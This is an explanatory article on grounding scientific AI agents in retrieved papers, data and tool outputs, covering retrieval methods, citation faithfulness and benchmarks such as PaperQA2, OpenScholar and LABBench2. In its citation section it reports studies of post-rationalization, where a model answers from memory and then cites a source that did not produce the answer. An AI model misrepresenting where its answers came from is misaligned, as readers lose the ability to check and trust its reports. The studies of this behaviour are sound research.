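# Grounding scientific AI agents in documents, data and tool outputs

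## What does it mean to ground a scientific agent?

A scientific AI agent is a language model that searches the literature, queries databases and runs software, then uses the results to answer a research question. Grounding means making the agent's statements and actions depend on evidence it has been given or has fetched, so that a reader can check the statements against that evidence. *MARVEL* (Mukund, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example, an assistant built for LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. The assistant draws on ten years of papers, doctoral theses, about 14,000 technical documents and the detectors' electronic logbooks, and it cites what it uses. Problems at the detectors tend to come back after months or years, so a physicist with a noisy instrument needs the logbook entry from last time rather than a general account of noise.

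### Memory and context

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text so far, called the context. Training compresses a vast body of writing into the model's numerical weights. Its parametric knowledge is what it can state from training alone. Mukund and colleagues make the standard complaint about relying on this knowledge in science, that it is hard to update, verify or connect to a source. It also ends at a cutoff date, which Anthropic gives as June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, a current model. A paper published in October 2026, or a correction to an older paper issued then, can reach that model only through its context.

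The context is all the text and images available to a model when it produces its next output, including instructions, the question, earlier steps and any documents. Claude Fable 5.2 can take in a million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives a rule of thumb that 200,000 tokens make about 500 pages, so a million tokens make roughly 2,500. That is a tiny part of any scientific field's literature, so a person or a system has to choose what goes in.

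Context injection means placing documents, records or tool outputs in the model's context. A system's designers can arrange for relevant passages to be there when the model starts, or the agent can request material as it works. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) describes a move towards the second approach, in which the agent keeps light references such as file paths and web links and loads the contents only when it needs them. This is slower than having everything ready at the start, and many systems combine the two.

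### The agent loop

Anthropic defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Grounding a scientific agent depends mostly on the details of this simple loop.

The model cannot run anything itself. It receives the question and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request, such as the name of a database and a search term. The scaffold, the program around the model, reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the context. It then sends the whole context back to the model, which either makes another request or writes its answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle in five steps, using a weather tool that returns the number 25 and, in a separate field, the unit C.

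Tool output is what a tool returns. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model receives this output and the tool's description, but never the code behind the tool. If a database returns the wrong record, the model has only that record to work from.

### Where the design came from

The retrieval half of this design dates from 2020. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A retriever turned the question and every chunk into vectors and picked the chunks closest to the question, and a small language model wrote an answer with those chunks in its context. In one version, the probability of an answer y to a question x was a sum over the retrieved chunks z:

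p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), each retrieved chunk counts in proportion to how relevant the retriever scored it. To show that the evidence mattered, the researchers asked the system who held 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. With a Wikipedia index from the matching year, it got 70% right for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the other year's index, it got 12% and 4%. Swapping the index changed the answers without any retraining. The model also used knowledge stored in its parameters. On one question set, it correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved chunk contained the answer.

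The loop came two years later in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted PaLM-540B, a large Google model, with a few worked examples that alternate a written thought, an action and an observation. The actions were to search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish. The context at step t is everything up to then, c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t), where o is an observation and a is an action. A thought is an action that changes only the context. The method scored slightly below reasoning without lookups on multi-step questions (27.4% against 29.4%), but did better at checking factual claims (60.9% against 56.3%). The team also read 50 correct runs of each method on the multi-step questions, and found invented facts or reasoning in three of the runs with lookups (6%) and seven of those without (14%). With so few runs, the difference is only suggestive.

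*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed *ReAct*'s gains in a text-based game to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task, and found little benefit from interleaving thoughts with actions. Developers now train models to use tools, which makes them less dependent on examples. *Search From the Start* (November 2026) applied this approach during pretraining with QueryLM, a model that learns to search from the beginning. QueryLM answers worse from memory than comparison models with the same training budget, but it is better at giving the answer that the supplied evidence supports. The advantage was clearest where the researchers had rewritten the evidence to support a false value. Following the supplied evidence is desirable in a grounded model, but it also carries a risk, because the model can repeat errors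 in that evidence.

### One question, step by step

The compound, enzyme and papers in this example are invented. A chemist wants to dissolve a compound, K-17, in 500 mL of buffer at ten times its IC50, the concentration that halves the activity of a human enzyme. What mass of free-base K-17 should the chemist weigh out?

| Step | The model's output | What the scaffold adds to the context |
|---|---|---|
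| Start | None yet | Instructions, descriptions of three tools, the chemist's question |
| 1 | A request to search the literature for K-17 and the enzyme | Titles and short previews (snippets) of Papers A, B and C, with no IC50 in any of them |
| 2 | A request to open Paper A | A passage with an IC50 of 8.0 µM for the human enzyme at pH 7.4 |
| 3 | A request for K-17's record in a compound database | Molar masses: free base 412.5 g/mol, hydrochloride salt 449.0 g/mol |
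| 4 | A request to run 10 × 8.0e-6 × 0.5 × 412.5 | The number 0.0165 |
| 5 | The answer: 16.5 mg, citing Paper A for the IC50 and the database for the molar mass | Nothing further |

The context only grows in this example. By step 5 it holds the question, the model's own requests, three snippets, one passage, one database record and one bare number. The full texts of Papers B and C never entered it, and the search tool's ranking had already limited the agent to three papers. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of which documents matter in multi-step search, analyses only the documents logged as shown to the agent, because a document the agent never saw cannot have influenced it.

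The figure of 16.5 mg appears in none of the sources. The evidence for it is a chain of a passage, a record, an expression and an output. The model supplied even the unit, since the calculation returned 0.0165 without marking it as grams. A citation to Paper A alone would therefore not let the chemist check the figure. The chemist needs provenance, the record of which source, tool call, version and input each number came from. With that record, checking the answer takes about a minute.

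### Four things that can be true of an answer

Asking whether an answer is "grounded" combines several questions that people often treat as one. In the trace, the answer is true, the evidence supports it, the citation points to that evidence, and the evidence actually produced the answer. Small changes to the trace can make each of these four conditions fail separately.

Suppose the 8.0 µM in Paper A is a misprint for 0.8. The agent reads the passage correctly, calculates correctly and cites exactly what it used, but its answer is ten times too high. Checking the agent's work against its sources will not reveal the error. Finding it takes another measurement or a correction notice. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that an answer can be wrong even when its citation is correct, because the cited document contains false information.

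Now suppose that Paper A is about the mouse enzyme, and that the human enzyme happens to have the same IC50. The agent takes the number, cites Paper A, and is right by luck. Its answer is unsupported, meaning that the evidence in the context does not establish it, but a test that compares answers with a key would mark it correct. A tester can catch such cases by removing the evidence for a fact that remains true. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) describes an example in which the passage naming the city where a museum's founder was born is removed. An agent that still names the city is no longer answering from the text. The paper's own trained agent correctly declined to answer. Across four kinds of edit that changed what the evidence supported, it responded properly 69% of the time on average, compared with 92% when the edit was only a paraphrase.

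A citation can also be wrong even when the agent uses its source correctly, as when it relies on Paper A but cites Paper B, a real paper about how K-17 dissolves. This is a wrong-paper citation, in which the cited paper exists but does not support the claim. Anyone who opens Paper B will see the error, but it may go unnoticed if nobody does.

The remaining failure is not visible in the output. Suppose the model's training text included a review with the 8.0 µM value. The model writes the number from parametric knowledge and then cites Paper A, which also contains it. The answer is true and Paper A supports it, but Paper A had no part in producing it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes that causal influence as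 an assumption that usually goes unverified.

Grounding matters even when the answer is right, because evidence changes. If the publisher corrects the value in Paper A from 8.0 to 0.8 µM, an agent that answers from the paper will change its answer, but one that answers from memory will still give 8.0 µM and cite the corrected paper.

Reading an agent's output cannot establish whether the evidence affected it, so researchers change the evidence and run the agent again. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) removes everything that an agent cited and, as a control, removes the same number of uncited items, since losing any material might make the output worse. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, five passages per question, then copied four words of the model's answer into a passage it had not cited.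 In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After the edit, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

The citation followed the planted words for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cited sentences on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on web text. Three agents that other teams had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better, and the test would probably have detected an improvement of seven points. Wallat and colleagues had reported up to 57% for Command R+, a much larger model, but without the control that Khan and Bhuyan added. Khan and Bhuyan raise a fair objection to the whole method themselves. The edited cartoon passage does contain the planted words, so a model with instructions to answer from the passages might just be following them. The test also shows only how a model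 picks its citation, not where the answer came from. The models tested are small or ageing, and the rates may be quite different for the ones that laboratories use in December 2026.

### Why science is harder

All of this can also go wrong with questions about films, but in science the wrong answers are harder to spot. Suppose the model mistakenly takes the molar mass of the hydrochloride salt from the database record. The calculation then gives 18.0 mg, about 9% too much. This is a silent failure, a wrong result with no error message or warning. An experienced chemist would probably notice a thousandfold error from confusing micromolar with nanomolar, but not an error of 9%.

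Coding agents have a similar problem. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) describes plans that are coherent but refer to functions that do not exist in the code. A test suite can catch many of these mistakes, but the chemist has no equivalent for checking an IC50.

A scientific value also depends on the conditions under which it was measured, and the paper reporting it may later be withdrawn. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field's data as heterogeneous, multi-scale and full of uncertainty, and includes timeliness and traceability among its standards for a good dataset, along with accuracy and completeness. In the chemist's case, Paper C might give an IC50 of 21 µM at a different pH without either paper being wrong. Or Paper A might have been withdrawn last year, with the notice on a page that the agent had no reason to open. The agent in the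 trace read only one paper, so it would have missed both the other value and the withdrawal.

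## How does an agent find the right passages in the scientific literature?

The agent in the K-17 example opened Paper A because a search tool had put it among three results. Tens of millions of scientific papers exist, so the search largely determines what an agent can get right. Most systems search in several stages. Software converts PDFs to text and cuts the text into chunks, which the system indexes and retrieves as units. A fast method picks perhaps a hundred candidate chunks, a slower one ranks them more accurately, and the top few enter the model's context. Some systems also follow citations from the papers they have found. Later stages cannot recover a passage that an earlier stage dropped, but the agent can search again.

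### From PDF to chunks

A PDF stores the positions of characters on a page but often does not record which of them form a paragraph, a table cell or a reference list, so a parser has to infer this. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Engineering Blog*, describe parsing errors at FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory where they were using a language model to write encyclopedia articles about human genes. They found nine errors in a sample of 40 articles. Six were mix-ups between genes, two came from misread tables, and one came from a reference list that the model treated as article text. Their parser, PyMuPDF, used a line break both to separate table columns and to mark a new line inside a cell, so the model could not distinguish the two. The team switched to Grobid, a parser for scientific papers that labels sections and table cells. In a later batch, outside reviewers marked 23 of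 171 statements as wrong, but none of these errors came from a table or a reference list.

Chunk size is a compromise. Suppose Paper A names the mouse enzyme in its methods section and gives the IC50 two pages later. Short chunks separate the number from the species, and the agent may retrieve only the number. Long chunks keep them together but mix several topics, which makes them harder to match to a specific question, and they take up more of the context. Developers have chosen quite different sizes. FutureHouse used about 9,000 characters, with neighbouring chunks overlapping by 750. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) used blocks of 250 words and attached the source paper's title to each one as a hint of its subject.

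### Matching words and matching meaning

The standard way to score a chunk by its words is BM25, a formula from the early 1990s. For a query q and a chunk d, it adds up a contribution from each query term t:

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L)]

IDF(t) = ln[1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5)]

Here f(t, d) is the number of times term t occurs in chunk d, |d| is the chunk's length, L is the average chunk length, N is the number of chunks in the collection, and n(t) is the number of chunks that contain the term. The constant k₁, often 1.2, limits how much repeated occurrences of a term raise the score, and b, often 0.75, lowers the scores of long chunks.

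In a collection of 10,000 chunks of equal length, "K-17" occurs in three chunks and "enzyme" in 4,000, so BM25 assigns them weights of 7.96 and 0.92. A chunk that contains "K-17" once and "enzyme" three times scores 7.96 + 0.92 × 1.57, or about 9.4. A chunk that contains "enzyme" ten times but never "K-17" scores about 1.8. Rare terms dominate the score, which suits a field full of compound names and gene symbols. But a chunk that calls K-17 "the inhibitor" and the enzyme by another name scores zero.

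Embedding search can find that chunk. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the query's vector q and the chunk's vector d:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

In two dimensions, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and have a cosine of 0. The system can compute the chunk vectors in advance, so a new question requires only one new vector and a search for its nearest neighbours. Sentences about K-17 and K-71 may have nearly the same vector even though the compounds are different, a weakness that is roughly the reverse of BM25's.

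Many systems therefore run both searches. BM25 scores and cosines are on different scales, so adding them makes little sense. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common solution, reciprocal rank fusion, which uses only each chunk's position in the two lists. A chunk's combined score is the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over both lists, where 60 is a conventional constant. This favours chunks that both searches rank fairly high. For example, a chunk ranked third and fourth scores 1/63 + 1/64 = 0.0315, which beats the 1/61 + 1/80 = 0.0289 of a chunk ranked first and twentieth.

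### Reranking, and how to measure recall

An embedding model processes the query and the chunk separately, so it cannot check whether the chunk answers the question. A reranker processes them together, which is too slow for millions of chunks but practical for a hundred. Asai and colleagues trained their reranker on made-up queries. A large model, Llama 3 70B, rated passages from 1 to 5 for each query, and the reranker learned to separate passages rated 4 or 5 from those rated 1 or 2. Their system also allows at most three passages from any one paper and gives extra weight to highly cited papers.

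Recall at k measures whether the search has found what it should:

recall@k = (relevant passages in the top k) / (all relevant passages)

Suppose four passages are relevant to K-17's IC50. A search ranks Paper A's value 2nd, Paper C's 7th, a value from a thesis 15th, and a notice withdrawing Paper A 60th. Recall is 1/4 in the top 5, 2/4 in the top 10 and 3/4 in the top 20. If the system reranks the top 20 and passes five to the model, a perfect reranker would raise recall in the top 5 to 3/4. The withdrawal notice would still be missing, because only the top 20 passages reach the reranker.

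The invented example has a known number of relevant passages. Outside a test collection, nobody knows that number, so researchers need a substitute. Many use the reference list of a published paper. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) argues that such lists are not ground truth. People leave out relevant papers for lack of space or because they never came across them, and a search tool that finds those papers gets no credit.

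### PaperQA2

PaperQA2, a literature agent that FutureHouse released in September 2024, is still the subject of the best-documented study of which of these steps matter. In *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) tested it on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice biology questions. The question writers picked obscure findings that appear in the body of one recent paper but not in its abstract, so an agent has to find that paper and read its text.

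The agent model, GPT-4 Turbo, has four tools and chooses the order in which to use them.

- **Paper Search** takes keywords and, optionally, a range of years. A service such as Semantic Scholar, a free index of research papers, returns a dozen candidates by default. The software parses and chunks those it can get in full text and skips the rest.
- **Gather Evidence** uses cosine similarity to pick 30 chunks. A language model then processes each chunk on its own, alongside the question. It summarises whatever is relevant and gives the chunk a score out of ten, which sets the new order. A chunk of about 2,250 tokens becomes a summary of 200 to 400.
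- **Generate Answer** gives the best summaries, normally 15, to a model that writes an answer with citations.
- **Citation Traversal** looks for more papers among those that the good sources cite, and those that cite them.

One LitQA2 question was about which orientation the leucine at position 63 adopts in the fluorescent protein mSandy2. The agent first searched for "mSandy2 chromophore p-hydroxybenzylidene Leucine 63 rotamer", which is nearly the whole question, and found one paper and two pieces of evidence. A fixed pipeline would have answered from these results, but the agent searched again, for "mSandy2 chromophore structure and rotamers", and found two more papers and four relevant pieces of evidence.

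A few good sources can cite hundreds of papers, so citation traversal needs a rule for choosing among them. PaperQA2 starts from every paper with a summary that scored at least eight, and counts how many of these n papers cite each candidate. It discards candidates below a threshold of n/3, rounded up, and keeps up to twelve of the rest, starting with those cited by the most source papers. In one example from the paper, there were six sources, so the threshold was two. One candidate was cited by four sources, five by three, 29 by two and 428 by only one. PaperQA2 discards the 428, keeps the first six candidates, and fills the remaining six places with the most-cited papers among the 29.

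The rule is less selective in practice than this example suggests. About three-quarters of traversals started from three or fewer papers, which sets the threshold at one and therefore excludes nothing. The 45% that started from a single paper had no overlap to count, so the most-cited candidates were selected. This probably disadvantages recent and unfashionable papers.

PaperQA2 answered 66.0% of all the questions correctly, and 85.2% of those it chose to answer. People with biology-related doctorates, or working towards one, had about a week per set of questions, paid bonuses and full internet access. They scored 67.7% and 73.8%. The team then changed one part of the system at a time, running each version three times:

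| Change | Effect on LitQA2 |
|---|---|
| Fixed order of tools, with no agent | Lower accuracy (p = 0.015), mostly because it found fewer of the right papers |
| No summaries or relevance scores | Much lower accuracy (p < 0.001) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo writes the summaries | Worse than having no summaries |
| Summarise 10 chunks rather than 1 | Higher accuracy (p = 0.014), with gains levelling off at 20 to 30 |
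| No citation traversal | Fewer of the right papers (p = 0.022); accuracy also fell, less certainly (p = 0.069) |
| Different embedding model or chunk size | Little difference once 20 or more chunks reach the summariser |
| Grobid instead of PyMuPDF | No clear difference |

The team concluded that the agent, the scored summaries and citation traversal mattered, but that the choice of embedding model and chunk size did not. The evidence is strongest for the summaries. In a separate check, the passage containing the answer was nearly always among the top five after the summaries were scored. The evidence for citation traversal is more that it helps find the right papers than that it helps answer more questions.

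The negative results come from narrow tests. Skarlinski and colleagues tested embeddings and chunk sizes on 95 questions for which the agent had already found the right paper. The embedding model only had to get the key passage into the top 20 from a small set of papers, and every model they tried did so more than 95% of the time. Choosing from hundreds of millions of chunks is much harder. The parser test was narrow too. As the team notes, LitQA2 answers come from text and captions, so a parser that handles tables well can't help there, though the gene articles showed that it can help elsewhere.

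### OpenScholar

Asai and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), built OpenScholar to search 45 million open-access papers, which they split into 234 million passages. They took an existing embedding model and trained it further on scientific text, because general-purpose models often do poorly in specialised fields. For each question, OpenScholar uses this model to retrieve the 100 nearest passages. It adds candidates from keyword searches of Semantic Scholar and a web search limited to academic sites. A reranker then picks the passages that the language model will use.

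The model writes a draft with citations, then writes up to three comments on it, such as a note that the draft covers only one type of experiment. If a comment points to missing material, the system searches again before the model revises the draft. Finally, the system checks the citations. The new search does roughly the same job as PaperQA2's second search for mSandy2, but it is prompted by a weakness in the draft rather than by too few results.

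Sixteen scientists compared OpenScholar's answers with 108 answers by doctoral students and postdocs, who had spent about an hour on each. They preferred OpenScholar's answers 51% of the time when it used a small 8-billion-parameter model, and 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o. GPT-4o without retrieval won just under a third of its comparisons and invented most of its references. The difference between the two GPT-4o results shows how much the whole pipeline adds, but not how much of that comes from the retriever, the reranker or the feedback loop. The scientists particularly liked the breadth of OpenScholar's answers, so these percentages measure usefulness to a reader more than accuracy. The corpus of 45 million papers runs to October 2024, but the preprint's tests used an earlier version that stopped in January 2023.

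*Nature* published the OpenScholar work in February 2026. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), a press release, reports that OpenScholar outperformed GPT-4o by 6.1% and PaperQA2 by 5.5% in correctness. PaperQA2 may have been at a disadvantage because its designers tuned it on questions that a single paper answers, while many of OpenScholar's test questions need several. The press release also notes the researchers' view that such systems cannot fully automate literature reviews. According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), the institute has since developed the work into Asta, a research assistant, and DR Tulu, an agent that searches in many steps.

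### Nine systems and five cosmology papers

The ranking changes again in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Agents for Autonomous Scientific Discovery in Astrophysics* (Xu, Bolliet and colleagues, 2025). Its question set, CosmoPaperQA, contains 105 questions that cosmologists wrote about five influential papers. One expert graded all 945 answers from nine configurations.

| Configuration | Correct out of 105 | Accuracy |
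|---|---|---|
| OpenAI file search, better of two versions | 96 | 91.4% |
| OpenAI file search, other version | 94 | 89.5% |
| Google Vertex AI | 91 | 86.7% |
| OpenAI embeddings with a Gemini model | 90 | 85.7% |
| Gemini embeddings with a Gemini model | 89 | 84.8% |
| PaperQA2 | 86 | 81.9% |
| PaperQA2, modified | 77 | 73.3% |
| Perplexity, using web search | 18 | 17.1% |
| Gemini without retrieval | 17 | 16.2% |

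Access to the five papers makes a very large difference. The systems that had access mostly scored close together, with one question separating Vertex AI from the next configuration and ten separating the best system from PaperQA2. Xu and colleagues attribute OpenAI's lead to a tool that rewrites the query, runs keyword and embedding searches in parallel, and reranks the results. They suspect that PaperQA2's summaries "may dilute specific factual information".

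This is almost the opposite of FutureHouse's finding, but both could be right. A summary helps when the system must pick one relevant chunk out of thirty. If the system has already found the chunk and the question asks for an exact parameter value, summarizing can lose a digit or a condition. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation by switching the summaries off, and the systems differ in many other ways. Their questions also often name the paper that contains the answer, and the system had only five papers to search. Xu's team expects worse results in a larger collection.

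### Retrieving claims instead of passages

In *Large Knowledge Model*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) take rewriting much further than PaperQA2. They process every paper before anyone asks a question. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, extracts the paper's conclusions and premises and rewrites each as a claim that makes sense on its own. The model then links these claims into chains that record which premises lead to which conclusion, by what steps and under what conditions. Paper A might yield the claim that K-17 inhibits the human enzyme with an IC50 of 8.0 µM at pH 7.4. The species and pH would then stay with the IC50 value, whereas splitting the paper into chunks could separate them. The system holds about 1.4 billion claims, each linked to its source, and agents search them using both embeddings and BM25.

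The main test used 279 scientific claims from the SciFact-Open benchmark. For each claim, a system could return 50 papers and had to find those that support or contradict it. The Large Knowledge Model found 818 of the 1,125 known claim–paper pairs (73%), while the retriever released with the benchmark found 443 (39%). For contradicting evidence, the model's recall was 68%, compared with 47% for the retriever.

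The new system was worse than the older retriever at putting a relevant paper near the top. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the first relevant paper, and a search that finds none scores zero. The new system scored 0.536, rising only to 0.571 with a reranker, while the older retriever scored 0.717. The new system also found at least one relevant paper for fewer of the claims (85.3% against 89.7%). An agent that opens only the first result or two would have done better with the older retriever, but one that goes through all fifty would have seen far more of the evidence with the new system.

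The figure of 818 pairs also needs some caution, because human annotators had labelled only 460 of them. The researchers added the rest from papers that the two competing systems had returned, when two automated judges agreed that a paper was relevant. This is a reasonable way to handle not knowing how many relevant papers exist, but it makes the result depend on those judges.

Rewriting the literature in advance also introduces errors. Huang and colleagues checked 3,904 extracted items from 100 papers and confirmed that 0.97% were false. In the typical error, the model extracted the right number but attached it to the wrong thing. At that rate, 1.4 billion claims would include about 14 million false ones, which any agent could retrieve in a search. The check did not measure what the model had left out.

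GPT-5.4 answered 74.1% of chemistry questions correctly with the system, 72.8% with an ordinary commercial search service, and 64.8% without retrieval. On a set of biomedical questions, the system beat the search service by one question. So most of the benefit came from having retrieval at all. A second test, in which the writing model, GPT-4o, always had the same ten papers, gives better evidence for the reasoning chains. Adding the chains for the top three papers raised a combined score for citation precision and recall by about five points.

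### Does an agent still need an embedding index?

All of these systems use embeddings. Several studies from 2026 suggest that an agent may not need them, since it can try one set of keywords, look at the results and try another.

*SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about scientific papers. The team gave the agent DR Tulu a collection of 200,000 papers and changed only its search tool. On questions with one correct paper, and with ten results per search, the agent found that paper 81.2% of the time with BM25, 63.0% with gte-Qwen (an embedding model built from a language model) and 49.3% with ReasonIR (a retriever trained for questions that need reasoning). The team attributes the gap to DR Tulu writing its queries as strings of keywords, whereas the embedding models learned from natural sentences. In a further test with five results per search, adding eight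 keywords and some publication details to the start of each paper raised BM25's score by eight points but barely helped the others.

The embedding models were at a disadvantage, however, because Hu and colleagues gave each paper a single vector, computed from up to 32,000 tokens. PaperQA2 and OpenScholar have one for every chunk. A single vector for a whole paper tends to lose the kind of detail these questions asked about. BM25's lead also disappeared on open-ended questions with several relevant papers, where gte-Qwen scored 33.0% and BM25 scored 30.7% on a weighted recall that counted the two most relevant papers double.

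*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops the index and lets an agent search the raw files with terminal commands, mainly grep, which finds every line that contains a given pattern but does not rank the results. The test was BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions about a fixed collection of around 100,000 web documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 80.0% correctly with terminal commands and 69.0% with a strong embedding retriever, and the terminal version cost 29% less.

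On a sample of 100 questions with a smaller model, GPT-5.4 nano, the terminal agent answered 73 correctly and the embedding agent 45, even though the terminal agent came across only 28% of the relevant documents on average, compared with 57% for the embedding agent. Finding more documents therefore does not explain the gain. Once the terminal agent had one useful document, it could search inside it for a name or a date and use what it found to start the next search. This works well when a question has one answer and one good document leads to it. It would suit the chemist much less, because the chemist needs every published IC50 for K-17 and any withdrawal notice.

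The term "keyword search" is too broad because it covers both BM25 and grep, which performed differently on the same sample. When the agent could only submit queries and receive ranked results, embeddings beat BM25 by 45 to 32. With only grep and a command for opening files, the agent scored 61. Li and colleagues' result therefore mainly supports letting agents look inside documents, and only secondarily counts against embeddings.

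Two further comparisons support the same conclusion, though they have less bearing on research literature. *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) reports that an agent searching PDFs with grep-like tools performed about as well as a vector database, though the database used simple 300-token chunks. Sen and colleagues tested grep against embedding search on 116 questions about long chat histories. Grep scored higher with all ten combinations of model and scaffold when results went straight into the context. When the results went into a file that the agent had to open, embeddings scored higher with five of the ten. The scaffold mattered about as much as the search method. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep scored 93.1% in one scaffold and 76.7% in another. Every run in the higher-scoring scaffold began with 15 results from an embedding search, so even the "grep-only" runs there had some help from embeddings.

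Scale is the main obstacle to searching without an index. When Li and colleagues doubled their collection to 200,000 documents by adding unrelated ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell by 13.6 points and its number of tool calls more than doubled. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and the agent ran out of tool calls before it had an answer on 20 of the 100 questions. OpenScholar's collection is over a hundred times larger than that. For a folder of a few thousand papers, an agent with grep probably does at least as well as one with an embedding index, and grep needs no preparation. For the literature as a whole, an agent still needs a retrieval step that narrows millions of papers down to a few dozen before it can search inside them. BM25 may do that as well as embeddings when the agent writes its queries as keywords.

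## In what form, and how much at a time, should evidence enter the context?

Once a search has found Paper A, the scaffold has to get the paper's evidence to the model. It can load the whole paper, the passage with the IC50, or a summary of that passage. It can paste the text into the context or save it as a file for the agent to open. It can do this before the model starts or when the agent requests it. After another fifty tool calls, the scaffold may also have to remove Paper A from the context to make room.

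Researchers mostly test complete systems, in which all of these choices vary together. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou et al., 2026) is a useful exception. It has about 1,900 biology research tasks, some of which come in several versions that differ mainly in how the evidence reaches the model.

### The same questions with and without the paper

LABBench2 has 101 tasks about figures and 100 about tables. People who had or were working towards doctorates in biology or related fields wrote the questions. They were told that only the figure or table should contain the answer, so a model can't answer from the paper's text alone. Each task has three modes. In image mode, the model receives a picture of the right figure or table. In paper mode, it receives the whole PDF and has to find the figure or table itself. In retrieval mode, it receives only the question, so it has to find the paper too.

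These are the best scores on Edison Scientific's *LABBench2*, the leaderboard run by the company that built the benchmark, which Edison Scientific last updated in March 2026:

| What the model receives | Figures | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 66.3% (GPT-5.2) | 95.0% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Whole paper | 64.4% (GPT-5.2) | 88.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Question only | 42.6% (GPT-5.2) | 70.0% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |

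The figures column is easier to interpret because GPT-5.2 led in all three modes. Its scores correspond to 67 correct answers out of 101 when it was given the figure, 65 when it had to find the figure in the paper, and 43 when it also had to find the paper. The first drop, of two questions, could easily be chance, since Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* (2026), which reran parts of the benchmark in June, reported a standard error of five points on the image questions. The second drop, of 22 questions, is far more than chance would explain.

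However, the three leading runs may have had different settings. Inspect Evals lists 56.4% as the original result for GPT-5.2 on images without tools, so the run that scored 66.3% probably had tools. Tools can help even when the evidence is already in the context, because a model can use them to crop and enlarge part of a figure. On a different test, which measures reasoning about complex charts, Google DeepMind's *3.7 Flash* reports 84.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash without tools and 88.7% with them.

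Three different models had the top scores on tables, so the difference between two top scores is only the minimum that the higher-scoring model lost. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95% on images, and the best score by any model on whole papers was 88%, so Claude Opus 4.5 lost at least seven points. By the same reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 lost at least 18 points when it had to find the paper.

The gap between image and paper measures the difficulty of finding the right item among distracting material, plus anything lost when software converts the PDF. The gap between paper and retrieval is harder to interpret because it includes failed searches but can also include searches that find the paper and return its text without the figure.

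A rough calculation suggests that this second problem is common. With tools, GPT-5.2 answered 81.5% of LABBench2's questions about the text of papers it had to find, so it presumably found the right paper at least that often. If it had found papers at the same rate for the figure questions, and then read them as well as it read the supplied PDFs, it would have scored 0.815 × 0.644, or about 52%, but it scored 43%. The papers for the two sets of questions may not be equally hard to find, but Laurent and colleagues similarly argue that models can now find papers fairly reliably and that the bottleneck is getting the information out of them.

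GPT-5.2 Pro scored 85.1% on questions about the main text of papers but only 36.8% on questions about their supplements, the highest score on the leaderboard in each case. Laurent and colleagues suspect that supplements are harder because they mix formats, including PDFs, spreadsheets and separate images.

All of this favours loading a known source in advance. A chemist who already has Paper A as a PDF should attach it, especially if the IC50 appears only in a figure. Fetching on request makes more sense when nobody knows yet which papers matter.

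### DNA sequences, inline or in a file

LABBench2 also has 400 tasks about DNA and protein sequences, made from 20 templates with 20 variants each. In one template, the model must supply primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark out a stretch for copying. A program grades the primers by simulating the copying reaction with them. Where a task allows it, the sequence can be given inline (in the text of the question), given in a file, or left out so that the model has to retrieve it from a database.

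Inline delivery generally gave slightly better results than files for models that accepted both. GPT-5.2 Pro's interface did not accept the necessary file types, so its low file scores mean little. Retrieval always gave very poor results, even with tools. GPT-5.2 scored 9.5% on the retrieval version without tools, and 11.5% when Inspect Evals ran it again. A model without tools cannot look anything up, so those scores mostly measure what it can do from memory.

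The model has the right sequence in both the inline and file conditions, so the gap between them reflects only how it handles the input. The gap between file and retrieval reflects whether it can get the sequence from the database, and for sequences this is by far the larger problem.

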